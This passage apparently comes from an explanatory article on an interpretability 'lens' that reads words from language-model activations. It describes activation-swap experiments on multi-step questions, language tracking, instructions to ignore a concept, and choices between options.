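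The lens's words describe only a small part of an activation. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers estimated the whole pattern for the intermediate step by averaging activations from prompts that implied it. The part the lens could describe accounted for roughly 10% to 15% of the variation in these patterns, but swapping that part alone changed the answer as intended on 61% of the questions. Swapping the rest worked on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers also prevented that swap from affecting the describable part. For these questions, the part the lens could describe seems to matter most for the answer.

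A word can also appear without doing any work. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in one language and set it different tasks. The lens showed the name of the language about equally often in every task, but swapping "Spanish" for "French" affected only some of the answers:

| Task for a Spanish passage | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
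| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Does the passage switch languages? (It includes a French sentence.) | Yes | Yes |

"The passage is in Spanish" is true in all four cases, and the lens would suggest it as a step in each, but the swap supports it as a step only in the first two. The model must also use information about the language to continue the passage, but it does so through activations that the lens doesn't describe.

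The model had to track the number of characters to break lines of text at a certain width, yet no numbers appeared in the lens until the researchers asked about the count. A missing word is therefore weak evidence that a step is missing, especially since the basic lens covers only words that are single tokens and is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model, so people outside Anthropic can examine its behaviour.

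As with the Texas features, researchers still have to work out what the words in the lens say about the model's computation. When the researchers told a model to ignore a concept while it copied an unrelated sentence, the concept appeared in the lens more often than when they gave no instruction, but less often than when they told the model to think about it. Someone who saw only the word "orange" could not tell whether the model was following an instruction to think about oranges or failing to follow an instruction to ignore them.

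Another experiment came closer to identifying a judgement. The prompt listed a series of choices between A and B, ending in A, and described the last outcome as having made the model happy or sad. It mentioned both repeating the last choice and switching, but the lens strongly showed only the option that suited the outcome. A mere echo of the prompt would probably have shown both. Swapping the two options in the activations reversed the model's choice. To apply this design to the Dallas question, an interpreter could mention both Texas and Ohio in the prompt before asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, then check whether only "Texas" is active and whether swapping in "Ohio" changes the answer to "Columbus".
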